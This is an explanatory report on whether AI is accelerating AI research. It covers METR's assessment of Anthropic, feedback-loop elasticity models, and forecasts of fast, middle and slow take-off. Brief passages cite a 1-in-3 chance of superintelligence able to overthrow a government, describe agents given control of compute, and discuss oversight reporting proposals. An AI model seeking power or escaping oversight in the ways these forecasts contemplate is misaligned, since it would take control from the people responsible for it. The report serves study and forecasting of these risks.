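In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has passed the threshold of two. The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether Anthropic counts as having crossed the threshold depends largely on how it treats that uncertainty.

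In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at the laboratory now control an undisclosed share of its computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

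The two remarks are compatible, because in the first Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors, the weakest of the three meanings. Neither remark shows how much progress has sped up. Improvements get harder to find, so the extra research effort from AI could be only enough to keep progress steady. More frequent releases aren't proof of faster progress either, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

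### Fifteen per cent per point

Faster progress would count as self-sustaining acceleration only if it continued with staff and chips held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The loop accelerates progress if the product of three of them is more than 1:

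- **Returns to research:** how much efficiency eventually rises with research effort. This is r.
- **Effect of ability on research:** how much research effort rises with AI's ability.
- **Effect of efficiency on ability:** how much ability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

The effects of the three links multiply, so one weak link can stop the acceleration. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain link is the one from AI's ability to faster algorithmic progress.

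Cunningham and colleagues therefore worked out how strong that link would have to be. They assumed an r of 1, and measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models suggest that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop then works as follows:

1. AI gains one point, which raises research effort by 15 per cent.
2. With r at 1, this eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient.
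3. That adds 15 × 0.065 points, or about one more point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They treated the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll as the improvement between the two models, which works out to about 9 per cent per point.

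At 9 per cent, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.35 of a point, and so on. One point would eventually become about 2.4, but the loop would not sustain itself. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

The 9 per cent figure may well be too high. The poll probably overstates the gain, and it measures people's output, which is only one part of research effort. The gains in METR's survey would come to only about 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points.

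However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first 12 points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last four raised this to 4 times. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 28 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, so their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

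METR's later finding of a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. A one-off increase in research labour can also double the pace for a while, and Anthropic's staff and computing power were not fixed. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. If the loop is still weak, the speed-up should fade once laboratories finish adopting their latest tools. If it is strong, the pace should keep rising even when other inputs grow no faster than before.

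### Narrow abilities and growth spurts

The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at most things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. For example, AI might become superhuman at speeding up training code while remaining poor at work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

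Much of the evidence for faster progress comes from tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with less clear answers. METR's estimate for Anthropic also applies to well-specified tasks.

In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents work on how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, which is an open safety problem. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

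Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress could still improve many other abilities, because an AI trying to raise a test score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples.

Even narrow progress may come in temporary bursts, or "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose two parts of training each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a further gain of less than 1.1 times. The spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the first part too.

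Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work where checking results takes few resources, such as running models more efficiently, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of model.

Anthropic may already have an example of such a spurt. It regularly tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training. Code that is already optimised leaves much less to improve, so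 the rapid rise on this test may not continue.

### What companies could publish

Much of the uncertainty exists because AI companies do not share data they already have. The table lists the figures that would be most useful, mainly from Cunningham and colleagues' wish list.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each new model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
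| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | Whether better methods need more compute to pay off |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, over time | How fast research effort is growing, and so the value of r |
| Staff numbers, split by seniority and by type of work | How fast human research labour is growing |
| The share of technical advances that AI produces | How far research is already automated |
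| How researchers divide their time | Which tasks could become bottlenecks |
| Trials that give some staff a better model than others | How much research productivity rises per point of ability |

The last of these would test the 15 per cent threshold most directly. A laboratory could randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. The difference in results might be small, so the trial would need many teams or a large gap between the models.

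There is no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems that do research. Estimates of r therefore have to rely on data about staff and experiments, and will become less accurate as AI does more of the work.

Some of the information would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If managers say that doubling either one alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are probably strong complements. The answers would be opinions, but from people who regularly make decisions about staffing and compute.

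Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors, because companies use their newest AI internally first and could automate much of their research before anyone outside knew. The reports would cover measures of progress, how a company decides to give AI a larger role in research, how it oversees that AI, and any incidents the AI causes. If each company chooses its own measures, outsiders cannot tell whether one company sped up more than another or just measured progress differently.

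## Fast and slow scenarios compared by their inputs

Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence disagree about how fast AI will improve. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about research labour, algorithms, experiments and chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the fast end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

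Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden take a middle position in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They give about a 60 per cent chance that, once AI does all AI research, better software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten years into the same period.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is at the slow end. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the debate itself, Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

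The table adds a scenario in which people discover a new method and self-improvement plays no part.

| Scenario | Research labour | Algorithms | Experiment compute | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI outdoes the best human researchers in 2027 | Improve ever faster as AI takes over coding, then judgement | Slows AI researchers without stopping the acceleration | Keeps growing |
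| Davidson and Houlden | Rises 900-fold when AI takes over | Improve about 8 times as fast at first, then approach a limit | Fixed | Fixed |
| Erdil | AI does more each year, with full automation around 2040 | Self-improvement probably fizzles out early | Probably a bottleneck, along with data | Keeps growing and drives much of the progress |
| New method | People do the essential work | One discovery brings several years of progress | Enough to test and train one new system | Existing chips are enough |

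Davidson and Houlden estimate what happens after AI takes over AI research, not when that will happen. Someone could therefore accept their 60 per cent estimate and still agree with Erdil that an explosion before 2029 is unlikely.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible path to superhuman AI. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI then passes the human level around the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

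The group's later forecasts relied on a simulation, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December 2025. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then learns research judgement, and then drives an intelligence explosion. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would choose to keep over all their software engineers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028.

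The simulation originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding, but nobody knew how long a time horizon automation would require. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this value is 0.5. Three doublings raise it to 4, which means engineers work 5 times as fast.

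The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive in the group, an effect this large had less than a 4 per cent chance of occurring by November 2026.

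They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulation runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

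These methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem because they depend heavily on evidence from one company. The February date is also fragile, because it comes from runs that were very unlikely in the simulation and from treating 1.7 as if METR had measured it precisely. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

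### A year in the fast scenario

At the start of the year, AI writes nearly all the code and runs most experiments. People still make many of the decisions about what to try, and good judgement is scarce. Later in the year, AI becomes better than the best researchers at those decisions too. Labour is then plentiful, and the main shortage is chips for experiments.

How quickly progress would speed up depends on how strongly it compounds. If the pace is already twice the old rate, and doubles with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, it would reach 4 times the old rate after about 9 months, 8 times after another 4, and 16 times after 2 more. The first 12 months would bring about 3.4 years' worth of progress. That is a fast take-off, but the most dramatic changes would come in the second year.

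*AI 2027* assumes a much steeper rise. According to Davidson and Houlden, in one of the estimates behind it, an AI that is superhuman only at coding would make software progress 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher would make it 417 times as fast. At the higher speed, a year of software progress at the earlier rate would take less than a day. Most of the difference between the two comes from better research judgement, for which the evidence is still mixed.

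### Davidson and Houlden's three estimates

These forecasts built on Davidson's earlier "compute-centric" model from 2023, which combined growing spending on computing, research into better chips, and the gradual automation of work. Later models each cover part of this. Davidson's 2025 paper with Houlden covers software after full automation in more detail, while the AI Futures Project's simulation covers the years before full automation. The network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues covers the feedback through chips and investment.

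Davidson and Houlden's results depend mainly on three estimates. The first is the initial speed-up when AI takes over research. They suppose that 30 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. One of their methods assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and that λ is 0.6:

1. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8, times as fast.
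2. Having each of them think 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times as fast.
3. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast.

Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

The second input is r, the returns to research. The median estimate is 1.2, after allowing for fixed experiment compute, and the range is 0.4 to 3.6.

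Their third estimate is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They guess that training the first AI to automate research will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a large improvement. They expect a further gain of 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold. One reason is that people spend only part of their lives learning anything relevant to AI research. Another is that the brain may have far more connections than its limited experience can train well.

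In total, that leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. This is the weakest of the three estimates. Davidson and Houlden admit that it involves a lot of guesswork, and the largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is only about 100-fold, over three years.

### A year in the middle scenario

Before the year begins, software doubles in effectiveness every three months and accounts for half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. A year of overall progress is therefore equivalent to eight software doublings. With the median estimates, the year goes as follows:

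1. AI takes over all the research, and the first doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months.
2. With r above 1, the doublings get shorter. After about five months, software is improving nearly 11 times as fast as before the takeover.
3. As software approaches its limit, r falls below 1. By the end of the year, software is improving only about 5 times as fast as before the takeover.
4. The year brings about 35 doublings, or a little over four years' worth of overall progress.

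AI does all the research, and the number of chips stays the same. Experiments are scarce throughout, and easy improvements become scarce. Changing one estimate at a time shows which estimates matter most.

| Estimate | Progress in the first year at the low end | Progress in the first year at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, from 2 to 32 times | About 1 year | About 7 years |
| Returns to research, from 0.4 to 3.6 | About 1 year | About 11 years |
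| Distance to the limit, from 6 to 16 years of progress | About 3 years | About 5 years |

The limit matters least in the first year but largely determines how far software can eventually improve. With an initial speed-up of only 2, software improves twice as fast, but most of that gain makes up for the missing growth in chips, so overall progress is hardly faster than before.

Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact numbers, but they expect their main conclusion to hold more generally. They think progress over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as before, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a radically new kind of AI.

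### A year in the slow scenario

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and little new data from outside. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this self-improvement would continue through many tenfold gains. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett doubted that it would continue for more than one. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate one tenfold gain equals only about a year of progress.

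In a slow year, AI might do most of the coding while people choose the projects and judge the results. Laboratories would run short of experiments and of data on work that is hard to simulate. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and AI's help doubles one year's gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows 20-fold that year, or about 1.3 years of normal progress. If the easiest improvements run out, the pace falls back, and growth in chip supply again accounts for much of the progress.

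AI would still improve a lot. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### A year with one big discovery

A new method, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, could bring as much progress in a year as Davidson and Houlden estimate at the median, without any self-improvement. Suppose a small team finds a method in January that makes training 1,000 times as efficient. The team tests it for three months and trains a large model for another three. In July, the new model is three years ahead of the old trend. Ordinary progress from January to December adds another year's worth, for a total of four.

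The scarce input in this scenario is a new idea. AI does no more of the research than it did the year before, and doubling times don't get steadily shorter. The following year, progress returns to its old rate unless the new AI starts improving itself or someone makes another discovery. Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out this kind of jump because it assumes smooth trends.

### How much is AI speeding up research already?

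The fast and slow forecasts partly depend on how to interpret METR's estimate for Anthropic. Cotra worked out how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, because training compute grows too. Methods would therefore have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
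3. Faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner, so the gain now needs to be about 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times. If AI really produces this gain and the gain keeps compounding, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the labour gain is probably much smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

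Tadepalli also cites a survey at OpenAI in which the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He calculates that this multiplies labour by only about 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

Together with the extra experiment compute, this would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is well below METR's central estimate of 2, but just inside its range. The survey probably understates AI's total effect because it compares new models with an older one instead of with no AI. The survey also comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

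If AI progress speeds up mostly because of extra chips, it can keep accelerating only if the laboratory keeps adding chips faster than before.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI automates AI research in 2027, it may take much longer to surpass experts in other fields. Tadepalli notes that METR's assessment gives no evidence about how long that would take. AI can test a change to a training program on a computer, but learning to negotiate or run a factory may require data that AI labs do not have. Kokotajlo expects this lack of data to matter less as AI research accelerates, because better AI would learn from far fewer examples.

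Patel moved closer to Kokotajlo's view during 2026. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. It predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers sooner, within a couple of years and possibly within months.

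A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. These are a small set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel argues that such persistence, and the ability to connect ideas from different fields, could be even more useful in AI research, because AI laboratories mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

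Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. Another weakness of the comparison is that a computer can easily check a formal proof, whereas finding out whether a training method works for a large model can take months and a great many chips. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can generate and refine ideas than that it will speed up a whole laboratory by as much.

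In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down. Christiano was the best-known advocate of a gradual build-up, so a forecaster can expect smooth progress without expecting a long wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

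### Early signs

The scenarios should start to look different during 2027, particularly in data from inside the laboratories.

| What to watch | If self-improvement compounds | If self-improvement fades | If a new method causes a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at a leading laboratory | Keeps rising, perhaps to 4 times the old rate by autumn 2027 | Levels off or falls | Jumps once, then returns to normal |
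| AI's share of research | Grows to include choosing problems and judging results | Grows mainly in work that is easy to check | Need not change |
| Role of computing power | Progress speeds up even where experiment compute grows at its usual rate | Progress speeds up mainly where experiment compute grows unusually fast | A team with few chips may get there first |
| Differences between laboratories | The one with the best internal AI tends to pull ahead | Rivals keep catching up | Whoever has the method leads until others copy it |

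The figure for autumn 2027 comes from the invented compounding rule above, but any strong feedback loop should raise the pace noticeably within a year. METR could test this by repeating its assessment at Anthropic, especially if it also tracked experiment compute.

Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recent return to the front as evidence against a decisive advantage from self-improvement, since its models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months earlier. This evidence is fairly weak, because the other companies may have stronger models that they have not released, and DeepMind may also have benefited from automated researchers of its own.

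Faster progress in AI research would not by itself show that AI was about to surpass people at everything else. The most useful sign of that would be rapid improvement on long tasks outside computing, where AI gets little feedback and has few examples to learn from.
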